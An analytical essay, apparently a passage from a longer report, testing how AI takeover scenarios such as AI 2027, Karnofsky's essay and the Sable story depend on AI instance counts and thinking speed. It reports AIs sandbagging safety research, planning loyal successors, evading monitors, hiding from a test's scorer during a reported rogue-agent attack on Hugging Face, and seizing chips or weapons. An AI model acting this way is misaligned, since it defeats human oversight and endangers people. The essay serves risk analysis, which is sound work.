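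Agent-4 cares about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and treats its developers' rules as a nuisance. It deliberately does poor work on safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain finds signs of this, and its safety team asks to shelve the model, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps using the model and the AIs take over.

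Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument about AI research a year earlier in *Situational Awareness*, with larger numbers. He estimated that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers, or a million instances at 100 times human speed. He expected them to make about a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. For a lab with 1,000 researchers, that is 100,000 times the labour for ten times the progress, so progress scales with labour to the power of only 0.2. An AI workforce a hundred times smaller would therefore still make progress four times as fast as before automation.

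### How the forecast turns workers into progress

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the takeoff into four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder. By their definition, the company can use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these AIs as it has human researchers, and each has an effective speed, measured by how fast it finishes coding tasks, 30 times that of the company's best coder. The next milestones are a superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose experiments, then a superintelligent AI researcher, and finally superintelligence at every kind of mental work.

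The definitions of the two research milestones keep the same 30-fold advantages in number and speed, so the multipliers rise from 5 to 25, 250 and 2,000 mostly because the AIs think better. Showing that OpenBrain could run only a tenth as many instances would therefore not affect the main source of that growth.

Kokotajlo and Lifland build up the researcher's multiplier of 25 in steps, starting from the company's human staff:

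| Change | Effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 times |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 times |
| All of them are as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times |
| They think too much alike | 0.25 to 0.95 times |

Speed matters more than instance count here. Expressed as power laws, the first two rows have exponents of 0.57 for speed and 0.32 for instance count, so λ is near the bottom of the 0.3 to 0.7 range used below.

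The estimate for speed starts from an informal poll about working with less computing power, because someone who works 30 times as fast on the same chips has only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. The median answer from six AI safety researchers was that with a tenth of their computing power, they would progress at 60 percent of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent, because work at leading labs needs more computing power, and extrapolated to 22 percent for a thirtieth. Multiplying 30 by 22 percent gives research that is roughly 7 times as fast.

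The result is sensitive to that adjustment. Working 30 times as fast would speed up progress about 14-fold with the poll's own median of 60 percent, but less than threefold with the lowest answer, 20 percent.

A second estimate is based on the answers of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who were asked in an earlier survey to imagine 30 AI versions of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. They estimated that overall progress would be 1.5 to 20 times as fast as today, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this average to count algorithms alone, then multiplied it by 2.5 because the AIs would all match the best researcher, which again gives about 25. A third method, which multiplied many separate speedups together, gave 417, and they rejected it as too high. The first two methods both use the factor of 2.5, so they are not fully independent.

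### Cutting the instances and the speed

To see how the length of the takeoff depends on N and s, we also need to know how hard each step is. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people alone would take with no extra computing power: 4 years from coder to researcher, 19 more to the superintelligent researcher, and 95 more to general superintelligence. AIs shorten each step by the multiplier, which rises along the way. If it rises by the same percentage for each equal part of a step, the step takes

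t = T × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

Here T is the time people alone would need, and m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the start and end of the step. The three steps then take 0.4, 0.3 and 0.16 years, or about ten months in total. The forecast's own simulation gives similar times of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years.

Cutting the number of researchers by a factor of k divides the later multipliers by k^λ. Cutting their speed tenfold divides the multipliers by 4, because the forecast assumes people with a tenth of the computing power work at 40 percent of their usual pace.

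The coder stage is less sensitive to thinking speed and instance count. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster while research as a whole becomes 5 times faster. By Amdahl's law, this means that faster coding does not speed up about 19 percent of the work. If fewer or slower instances made coding only 10 times faster, the overall research speedup would fall from 5 times to 3.7 times.

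The table uses these rules for λ between 0.3 and 0.7. It assumes the company can always use its AI researchers as coders and can use its human staff instead if the AIs are slower.

| Change | Multiplier at the coder stage | Time from coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 months |
| A tenth of the instances | 4.3 to 4.8 | 1.4 to 3.2 years |
| A hundredth of the instances | 2.5 to 4.5 | 2.6 to 10 years |
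| A thousandth of the instances | 1 to 3.9 | 4 to 38 years |
| A tenth of the speed | 3.7 | 2.7 years |
| A hundredth of the speed | 1 | 11 years |

A tenfold cut in either the number of AI instances or their speed would stretch the takeoff beyond a year, so the claim that it happens "within months" is sensitive to both assumptions. The claim that AIs greatly speed up research is less sensitive, since a hundredth of the instances would still make algorithmic progress at least 2.5 times as fast.

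Speed reductions this large are plausible. At 100 tokens per second, GPT-5's effective speed is 0.36 to 3.6 times a person's, which is 8 to 83 times lower than the forecast requires. The forecast therefore depends on later models using far fewer tokens.

The longest times in the table are probably overestimates, because the calculation holds computing power fixed. Dean expects the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a company could make up for a hundredfold shortage of instances in less than four years.

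Uncertainty about how much work the research requires is even larger. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent interval for the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher runs from 2.3 to 380 years of human work, a factor of 165. By comparison, a hundredfold error in the instance count changes the length of this step by a factor of 4 to 25 if the simple power law holds. Their interval for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years. As a result, their 80 percent interval for the arrival of superintelligence, given a superhuman coder in March 2027, runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

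### Better judgement

The later multipliers depend on research taste, the forecast's term for deciding which experiments to run and what to learn from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25.

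The forecast then assumes that AIs could become at least 1,000 times better than the best people at choosing experiments. On a logarithmic scale, that is about six times the gap between the median and the best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the benefits of skill do not shrink sharply near the top of the human range, and that nothing suggests people are close to the limits of intelligence. These points make it likely that AIs could surpass the best people to some degree, but they don't show that a factor of 1,000 is possible.

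More instances can partly make up for weak judgement by debating the design of each experiment, watching it as it runs, and stopping it once the answer is clear. The forecast's threefold gain from 30 times as many workers comes from work of this kind. But if all the instances misjudge which ideas are promising, adding more of them will reduce bugs in the experiments without improving the choice of which ones to run.

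*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* raises a different objection. It argues that an AI can get good at solving problems only by encountering them, which for general abilities requires slow interaction with the real world. If so, running more instances or faster ones would not help much. The objection is strongest against the forecast's final step, from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence at everything. It is weaker against the earlier steps, because experiments in a data centre supply many AI research problems.

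### Can labour replace computing power?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its computing power in June to run AI researchers and 25 percent for their experiments. By September, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the multiplier to about 50, despite the enormous workforce. How much extra labour helps then depends on how well it can substitute for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

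software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, more labour can always make up for less computing power, but each further cut in computing power takes more labour to offset. With the same chips, 900 times the labour would make progress 42 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures for number and speed make it 21 times as fast, before adjusting for quality and lack of variety. A hundredfold cut in labour would slow progress by a factor of 13.

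If experiments and labour instead have to grow together, the number of chips limits how many researchers are useful, much as coordination does in Trammell's model. A lower instance count might then not reduce the multiplier, but the multiplier would never get far above the level this limit allows.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure which case is closer to the truth, using data on spending and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and computing power were good substitutes. In a second model, which measured computing power by the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of the leading models, each was of little use without the other. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments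 are informative about large models.

Defenders of a fast takeoff have a good reply even to the second result. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI coders to catch bugs before an experiment starts, end failed runs early, and move the company's chips quickly to its most valuable project. They estimate that this last change alone would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. All of these changes make better use of a fixed number of experiments. But once the waste is gone, the AIs have to learn more from each experiment, which again requires judgement.

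### Does the feedback sustain itself?

Even a large speedup could fade if each improvement made the next one much harder to find. Economists describe this with a number r, which says how many times AI research ability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. On a fixed stock of chips, with AIs doing all the research, growth accelerates if

λ × r > 1

The initial number of instances does not determine whether progress accelerates. A company with a tenth as many instances would take longer over each doubling, but its progress would still accelerate if λ × r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. λ therefore matters more than N here. If r is 2, the range of 0.3 to 0.7 for λ includes both outcomes. If r is 4, progress accelerates throughout that range. Making each AI faster or wiser may also avoid some of the diminishing returns that λ measures, which would make acceleration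 more likely.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate r with a short calculation. Suppose people alone would need ten years of research to create an AI that matches the company's median researcher, and five more to match its best. Between those two milestones, total effort grows by half (0.6 doublings) and the progress multiplier grows about fivefold (2.3 doublings), so r is about 4. If the second stage took ten years instead of five, r would be 2.3.

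*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, finds that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which suggests that r is above 1. In a later Forethought report, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate a chance of about 60 percent that such an explosion would fit more than three years of overall AI progress into one, and about 20 percent that it would fit in more than ten. *AI 2027* forecasts a much more extreme speedup, with 118 years of human-only software research done in about ten months. The two kinds of year differ, because Davidson and Houlden's are years of progress at the recent pace, with staff and computing power growing.

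Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not justified growth this fast. He argues that good ideas usually get harder to find, as happened with computer chips. Chip capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry greatly increased its research effort as each researcher's productivity fell 18-fold.

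This example can also support the other side. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of about 5. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, an r that high would have been more than enough for accelerating growth. Thorstad reasonably replies that growth in hardware is not growth in intelligence. He doubts that artificial agents became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years in any useful sense. The same doubt applies to Forethought's measurements, unless more efficient software also makes AIs better researchers.

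The time needed to produce each generation of AI also limits growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity within a finite time only if this generation time quickly approaches zero. At a multiplier of 2,000, a year of ordinary algorithmic progress takes less than four and a half hours, which leaves little time to train and test a new model. *AI 2027* partly avoids this problem by having its models train continuously, so the company doesn't have to start each generation from scratch. But each update still needs time on the chips, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. A takeover scenario could still be possible under this limit, because growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity within a finite time.

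### Naam's estimate and the evidence from Anthropic

Naam (2026) challenges the third premise most directly in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If this means that each gain brings a further gain 10 to 20 percent as large, an initial improvement would grow by only 11 to 25 percent before the effect died out. More chips would not make the feedback self-sustaining, because a larger AI workforce increases the first gain without strengthening the feedback.

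Naam argues that AI companies need exponentially more resources to keep up their pace, and that OpenAI's own figures show that its growing token use has produced little extra research. As of September 2026, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He grants that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that better data could prove him wrong.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided new data within six weeks. Its researchers examined internal data on models, computing power and staff. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

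The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including models from other labs lowers it to 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR had to leave it out.

Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research compute both double, progress doubles too, but labour accounts for only 55 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50 percent. This weakens the case that AIs could speed up research on a fixed stock of chips, as Forethought's software explosion requires. It matters less if the company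 keeps buying chips.

Figures on coding fit the idea that progress increases much less than the amount of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average 8 times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If this meant that coding had become 8 times faster, the Amdahl calculation above would give a progress multiplier of 3.4, or roughly a doubling of the overall pace. That is close to METR's estimate, although the amount of code is a poor measure of the speed of useful coding.

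Measurements of today's labs can't settle the dispute, because people still do part of the research and limit its pace, as the unautomated 19 percent does in the coder stage. Feedback that looks weak now could become much stronger once AIs take over the remaining work, or it could stay weak if experiments are the real limit. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because it predicts smaller speedups before that point.

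METR's findings led many people to move their forecasts earlier again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a twofold speedup in October 2026 is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030, after previously thinking it was most of a decade away. He argues that AI has advanced so quickly on problems with checkable answers that it could soon match the best human AI researchers. This is a good reply to the claim that progress has stalled. But his argument and much of METR's evidence rely on tasks with clear answers, while the later multipliers in *AI 2027* depend on judging research whose value is hard to check.

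### Whether anyone can stop it

A faster takeoff also makes it harder to stop an AI with the wrong goals. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. If Agent-3 ran at a tenth of the speed, they could keep up with each instance. By September, however, the main problem is that Agent-4 is much smarter than the Agent-3 instances that monitor it, and slowing Agent-4 down would not fix that.

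The multiplier also affects how much progress a company loses by pausing. A two-month pause gives up more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress at a multiplier of 50, but only ten months at a multiplier of 5. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to pause because their rival is two months behind, so a slower takeoff would give them less reason to ignore the safety team.

More time would not guarantee a different decision, though. OpenBrain's evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. Tools that read its internal activity raise alarms when it thinks about takeover, but they also raise false ones. If the takeoff lasted three years instead of ten months, researchers might build better tools, or the company might get used to the alarms and give Agent-4 more responsibility.

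## Takeover by a large number of human-level AIs

Holden Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes essay that AIs would not need to think far better than people to take over. Each AI in his scenario can do the work of a skilled remote worker, and the danger comes from how many of them there are. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the AIs win mainly because they come to think far better than people.

In Karnofsky's example, a company trains a human-level AI around 2036. The computers that trained it can run several hundred million instances for a year. The instances share an aim that conflicts with people's interests and coordinate to pursue it. They obtain servers and property that people cannot easily shut down, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", and from there they gather enough money, allies and weapons to overpower everyone else.

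In this essay, Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that people keep building AIs that share the aim of overthrowing humanity, and argues only that such AIs could succeed. The instance count matters a great deal because, in his view, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people.

### What the 300 million depends on

Karnofsky gets his figure of 300 million instances by dividing a training budget of 10³⁰ operations by the computation needed to run one instance. The computation needed per instance is very uncertain. Across Carlsmith's range of estimates for the computation needed to match the human brain, the same budget could run anywhere from 300,000 to 3 billion instances.

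As in Davidson's formula, though, the compute needed to run the AI largely cancels out, and the number of instances depends mainly on how much experience the AI needs in training. If the threefold ratio between training and inference for language models also held for Karnofsky's AI, its training would cover about 100 million years of experience at human speed. The table compares this with smaller amounts.

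| Experience the AI needs in training | Instances the same computation could run for a year |
|---|---|
| 100 million years (implied by Karnofsky's figures) | 300 million |
| 30,000 years (GPT-4, on Davidson's figures) | 95,000 |
| 30 years (roughly what a person needs) | 90 |

If an AI learned as efficiently as a person, its developer would have enough hardware to run about 90 instances. The developer could then buy or rent more chips, but it would not suddenly have an AI population the size of a large country. Karnofsky's figure therefore assumes an AI that learns very slowly but then works as well as a person.

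The amount of hardware required is also large by current standards. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's inference chips, performing 10³⁰ operations in a year would take about 130 million H100-equivalents, 8 to 12 times as many as were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 33 to 171 million agents on leading models is already a tenth to a half of Karnofsky's count, but it covers chips worldwide. A company with OpenAI's share of those chips could run 3 to 26 million agents.

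### Which steps survive a thousandfold cut

A thousandfold cut leaves about 300,000 instances, and the steps in Karnofsky's argument differ in how well they survive it.

Suppose each instance could earn $100,000 a year. In principle, 300 million instances would earn $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's annual output, but that much extra labour would drive down wages. A population of 300,000 would earn $30 billion without driving down wages, enough to buy 600,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at Dean's prices. Even 300 instances could buy 600 chips a year. Keeping the money would be harder, because the income of an AI that works for a company normally goes to the company. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could make a server farm look busy with its owner's work while using it for their own plans.

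Breaking into a particular computer system depends more on skill than on numbers. Karnofsky also describes AIs that infiltrate computers around the world until they can disable or control most other people's equipment. He thinks they might seize control of weapons this way if they greatly outnumber cybersecurity workers. There are several million cybersecurity workers, so a hundredth as many AIs as he assumes probably would not greatly outnumber them.

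Recruiting people takes even fewer instances. A few allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, and a population of 300,000 AIs could assign 30 instances to each of 10,000 allies. But a larger network would be easier to discover, since any member might reveal it.

AIs would struggle to secure a base against attack whatever the size of their population. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population could fit into a fairly small space, perhaps underground. But under his figure for the compute needed to run an AI, 300 million instances would need 130 million H100-equivalents, as many as the training run. Nobody could hide that many of today's chips, so most of the population would have to stay in ordinary data centres, where people could switch it off. A population of 300,000 would need about 130,000 H100-equivalents, which would still fill a large data centre. One rack of 72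 GB300 chips could hold 300 instances, but they would have little to defend it with.

The table gives a rough assessment of each step, assuming that every instance works at a human level and at human speed.

| Step | 300 million instances | 300,000 instances | 300 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Yes, but at falling wages | Yes | Yes, slowly |
| Breaking into computers | Possibly worldwide | Chosen targets | A few targets |
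| Recruiting people | Yes | Yes | A few |
| Holding a base | Too large to hide, but perhaps strong enough to defend | Hard to hide or defend | Easy to hide, hard to defend |
| Overpowering armed forces | Plausible | Only with a decisive weapon | Only after growing |

The last step is therefore the first to fail if there are fewer AIs. A workforce of 300,000 could not build enough military equipment to defeat the world's armed forces, although it might develop a weapon that made up for its small numbers.

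A low instance count might even strengthen Karnofsky's other argument, that a single escaped AI could copy itself onto more servers. If people restricted human-level AI to a small part of the available computing power, the escaped AI would have few competitors for the rest. He considers this situation more dangerous in many ways.

Whether that argument holds depends on why the count is low. If the owner has fewer chips, an instance still needs less than half an H100, so an escaped AI could run on many servers. But if each instance needs a thousand times as much computation, it takes up about 400 H100s. Few owners have that many to spare, and most would notice if someone else were using them.

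Some critics accept that such a takeover is possible but doubt that it depends on hundreds of millions of AIs. They argue that no company could find useful work for that many AIs within a year or two, and that by then its rivals would probably have similar ones. Somebody would have to organise the AIs, and their inventions would still have to be manufactured, tested and approved by regulators. Scientific research may be easier to divide among AIs than most other office work.

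These critics expect rivalry between governments to matter more. A government that feared falling behind might put its most capable AIs in fortified sites with their own power supply, and give them control of drones and other weapons. The AIs would then have their headquarters without building it or tricking anyone. This makes Karnofsky's conclusion less sensitive to the number of instances, because a few thousand at such sites could be enough. It also makes the conclusion depend on politics, and a military might monitor its AIs more closely than a company would.

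### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident gives some evidence about what a small population of AI agents can do. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had communicated without permission. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran on two models, an internal prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol.

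The main part of the attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, twelve days after the main attack began, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that the agents were already active against the site in May, so the full delay was longer.

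The 700 agents are less than one 400,000th of Karnofsky's population. If all of them had worked at human speed around the clock for twelve days, they would have done about 100 employee-years of work, but the true figure at that speed is lower because they joined gradually. In the same twelve days, 300,000 instances could do 43,000 employee-years and 300 million could do 43 million, although useful output would grow more slowly than the hours worked. A delay that did limited damage in July could therefore be disastrous with a much larger population.

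The agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test, and most of their concealment was aimed at the program that scored it. They did not try to earn money, recruit people or hold a base. OpenAI was also running them with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public models, and has since tightened its monitoring. The incident shows that hundreds of instances are enough to break into computers and work together, but it provides no evidence about the later steps of a takeover.

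One of the investigators was Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier report supplied Karnofsky's figures. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the incident feels more than halfway to a full takeover, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier. She thinks that by early 2027 AI agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation on an AI company's own computers. It could draw in newer and more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring, and grow as the company handed over more of its work.

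This route to takeover could start with about as many instances as the July attack, because the company would supply the chips for the rest. It therefore doesn't need a separate base, which is the weakest part of Karnofsky's argument. But "halfway" is a judgement about how far the agents' aims, deceptiveness and cooperation have come. Cotra has no comparable measure of how close AIs are to controlling a company or defeating an army. An operation that still depends on the company's chips would also end if someone found it and switched the chips off.

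### Whether the instances act as one

A population of 300 million people would have great difficulty agreeing on a secret plan, but AIs may find it much easier. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies that each run a million copies of one to three AIs. He described the result as "basically 10 minds" that would decide almost everything. If he is right, running more instances increases how much work the AIs can do, but only adding different models makes it harder for them to agree.

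Instances with identical weights should be good at predicting one another, and developers also train them to work in teams. But identical weights do not guarantee a common aim. If each instance cares about finishing its own task, two instances can still compete for the same chips. Instances also have different experiences, and a company may train some of them further for particular jobs. Amodei notes that a model can show a different personality in different circumstances, so a hostile aim might appear in only some instances.

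The July attack is evidence that separate instances can cooperate closely. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, yet they formed large teams. According to Cotra, they often pressured one another to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and several agents volunteered and ended their runs early. Karnofsky's argument depends on this kind of loyalty. It was probably easier because all the agents were taking the same test and faced the same obstacles. Agents that work for a bank, a hospital and an army would have less in common.

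At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to a quote in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a summary of the findings. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, reports that at least 20 agents considered whether to join in and three considered warning people. METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 agents tried to warn anyone.

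If 1,200 people each had an independent 1 percent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that nobody did would be about 1 in 170,000. The agents probably stayed silent because they shared a strong tendency to keep quiet, or a blind spot that kept most of them from considering a warning.

A larger population would need an even stronger tendency to keep a hostile plan secret. Suppose one instance in a million reports the plan. A group of 1,200 would almost certainly keep the secret, but 300 million instances would produce about 300 reports. The assumption of secrecy can therefore fail as the instance count rises. The plan would stay secret only if the instances were nearly unanimous, or if a small group made the plan and hid it from the others.

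Shared weaknesses can help people or the AIs. A test that exposes one hostile instance may expose all of them, and a bad plan may look good to every instance. But if a company uses some instances to monitor others, the monitors may share the same fault. Amodei extends this concern to the whole industry, where safeguards could fail together because AI companies use similar training methods and most systems may derive from a very small number of base models.

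### Whose instances would take part

The instances that one company runs right after training are the easiest to count. They start with the same weights and on the same systems, which makes coordination easier. The company can also watch them all and shut them down together.

Most AIs would be working for other people. Karnofsky's Cold Takes describes a world in which businesses use AIs for important decisions and armies use them to operate drones and aircraft. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. Karnofsky expects some to misbehave early, but he does not expect this to make the world stop using AI. His case is strongest if AIs everywhere take part, including those that people rely on for defence.

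If the other AIs stay loyal, the total number of instances matters much less. Suppose hostile AIs run on an eighth of the world's chips and loyal AIs run on the rest. The loyal AIs outnumber the hostile ones seven to one, whether the chips can run 300 million instances or 300,000. An error in the estimate of how much computation each instance needs therefore changes the ratio of AIs to people, but not the ratio of loyal to hostile AIs.

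Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries does not protect people if the AIs on all sides would rather cooperate with one another than with people. Amodei adds that loyal AIs might not be able to stop a small hostile group if attacking is easier than defending. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on the AIs' loyalties and on whether technology favors attack, not on the number of instances.

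Rogue AIs might also pay for their own computers. A variant of AI 2027 by a writer outside the AI Futures Project describes AIs that copy themselves without human oversight, some of which try to earn an income. They first appear in mid-2026, after a developer releases a capable model that anyone can download, and grow to about 100,000 instances by November. Growth from a single instance would take about 17 doublings, or roughly one a week.

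A population of rogue AIs can grow on its own income only if an instance earns more than its chips cost to rent. This depends on how many legal AIs compete for the same work, not on how many rogue instances there are at the start. If companies can rent millions of equally capable AIs, the price of an hour's work should fall towards the cost of the chips, leaving rogue AIs little profit to spend on growth. They could earn more from theft or fraud, but that would attract attention.

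Defenders of this scenario argue that the AIs could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so that finding one would not expose the rest. Police have had great trouble eliminating insurgent groups and hacker networks organized this way. But surviving is much easier than taking over. Governments and cloud companies could keep rogue AIs away from most new chips, and 100,000 rogue instances would be at most 0.3 percent as many as Epoch AI estimates for leading models. A self-funded population could be very hard to eliminate but never become large enough to overpower anyone, unless other AIs joined it.

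### Amodei's country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a "country of geniuses" with a population of 50 million appears in about 2027. The adviser has to consider whether the country is hostile, whether it could dominate the world through weapons, cyber operations, influence or manufacturing, and who else might use it to seize power.

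The 50 million figure comes from this comparison with a country, not from a calculation. Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires only that the hardware used for training can run millions of instances, which he says matches the computing clusters expected by about 2027. Elsewhere he refers to a million copies. The essay's figures therefore differ by a factor of up to 50, but its conclusion does not change.

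If Amodei's country of 50 million AIs were a thousand times smaller, it would have a population of 50,000. It would no longer resemble Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union, his examples of countries that people feared might take over the world. But each AI would still think better and faster than any person, and together they might well develop a decisive weapon or a persuasive political strategy. Amodei's argument is less sensitive to the number of AIs than Karnofsky's because it assumes much better thinking.

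Amodei regards the AIs' choices as the main uncertainty. He disagrees with people who say that training inevitably produces AIs that seek power, and thinks they are too confident about how training works in practice. He still sees a real risk, because training can go wrong in many ways and tests may miss the resulting problems. His examples include an AI that takes a moral idea to an extreme and one that concludes it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else.

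The count matters more if only some of the instances are hostile. If one in a thousand were, a population of 50 million would include 50,000 hostile instances, while a population of 50,000 would include only 50. Those 50 would have to hide from 49,950 loyal instances that were just as clever and fast.

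## Takeover by a single system that thinks very fast

Some takeover scenarios need only one AI, provided it thinks fast enough. An AI no cleverer than a person might still win if it had years to plan each move while its opponents had minutes. This argument depends mainly on s, the speed multiple. But in the best-known stories of this kind, most of the time passes while the AI waits for people, factories or experiments, so the scenario may be less sensitive to s than the argument implies.

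### The argument from speed

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes two of Bostrom's examples of large speedups. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds, and one running at a million times human speed could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom adds that if a friend dropped a teacup, it would seem to the slower mind to fall for several hours. That is a slight exaggeration, since a fall of one metre would seem to last about 75 minutes.

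Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used a similar example to argue that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. He imagines you confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Within a few years of your own time, he argues, you could think of helpful advice that would also set you free. A year for you would be about half a minute for them, but you would also have to wait for them to act. If they took ten minutes to read your advice, you would wait 19 years.

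*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) tells a story from the point of view of the fast thinkers, who are humans. The stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. The first message takes about six weeks to arrive, and the next starts ten years later. Humans eventually work out that slow and rather stupid aliens are running our universe as a simulation. They learn to communicate with the aliens, talk their way onto the alien computer network, and trick one of the aliens into making tiny machines that can build better machines. This takes three alien days and half a billion human years, so the humans think about 60 billion times faster. The instance count is very low, because nine people run the Earth for most of that time while nearly everyone else is frozen.

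However, the story does not isolate the effect of speed, because its humans may also be smarter than the aliens. The humans have an average IQ of 140, and they judge that the aliens' most brilliant scientists may be no better than human undergraduates.

Critch (2022), in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, recommends showing people a slow-motion film of a railway station, then asking them to imagine AIs that act 10 million times faster than people, to whom we would look as still as plants. Critch tried the argument on about 30 people, half of them with the film, and those who saw it spent more time thinking of ways that things could go wrong. His figure of 10 million appears to come from dividing a billion transistor cycles per second by a hundred neuron spikes per second. One commenter calculated from the frame rates that the film slows events only about 26-fold. Another thought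 a multiple of 100 was much more plausible and would leave the argument mostly intact. At that multiple, the slower side in a war or a business rivalry would in effect have less than four days for every year the faster side had.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares calculate that even if matching a single neural spike took a thousand sequential transistor operations, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. In an online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they explain that this is a claim about what is physically possible, not a prediction of how many operations a simulated neuron would need. The calculation covers only the signal a neuron sends, not its decision to fire, but they would be surprised if that decision took many more than a thousand sequential steps on circuits built for the purpose. Language models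 on today's chips are far from this physical limit.

### A fast dog

Vinge also gave the best-known objection to arguments from speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life. He called a human-level mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman", and thought the more important kind of superintelligence would differ in some deeper way. He also guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would be about 57,000 years for a mind running at a million times human speed.

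The objection affects some steps of a takeover more than others. People already steal data, commit fraud and persuade others to help them, so a fast human-level mind could do these things without any new kind of insight. Extra speed would not help with a step that no person could manage in any amount of time, but nobody knows which technologies no person could ever develop. Many inventions took centuries of accumulated work, and a fast mind could do that much thinking quickly if it had the necessary observations.

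### How fast Sable thinks

Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about Sable, an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic has just finished training. AI in Context collected the story's main figures while making a video version and lists them in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs (AI chips) for 16 hours. Sable thinks in vectors, which are lists of 16,384 numbers, and each chip produces 100 vectors per second. If a vector is worth one English word, a person thinking at 200 words per minute for 16 hours a day would need 14,000 years to think as many words as Sable does in that run.

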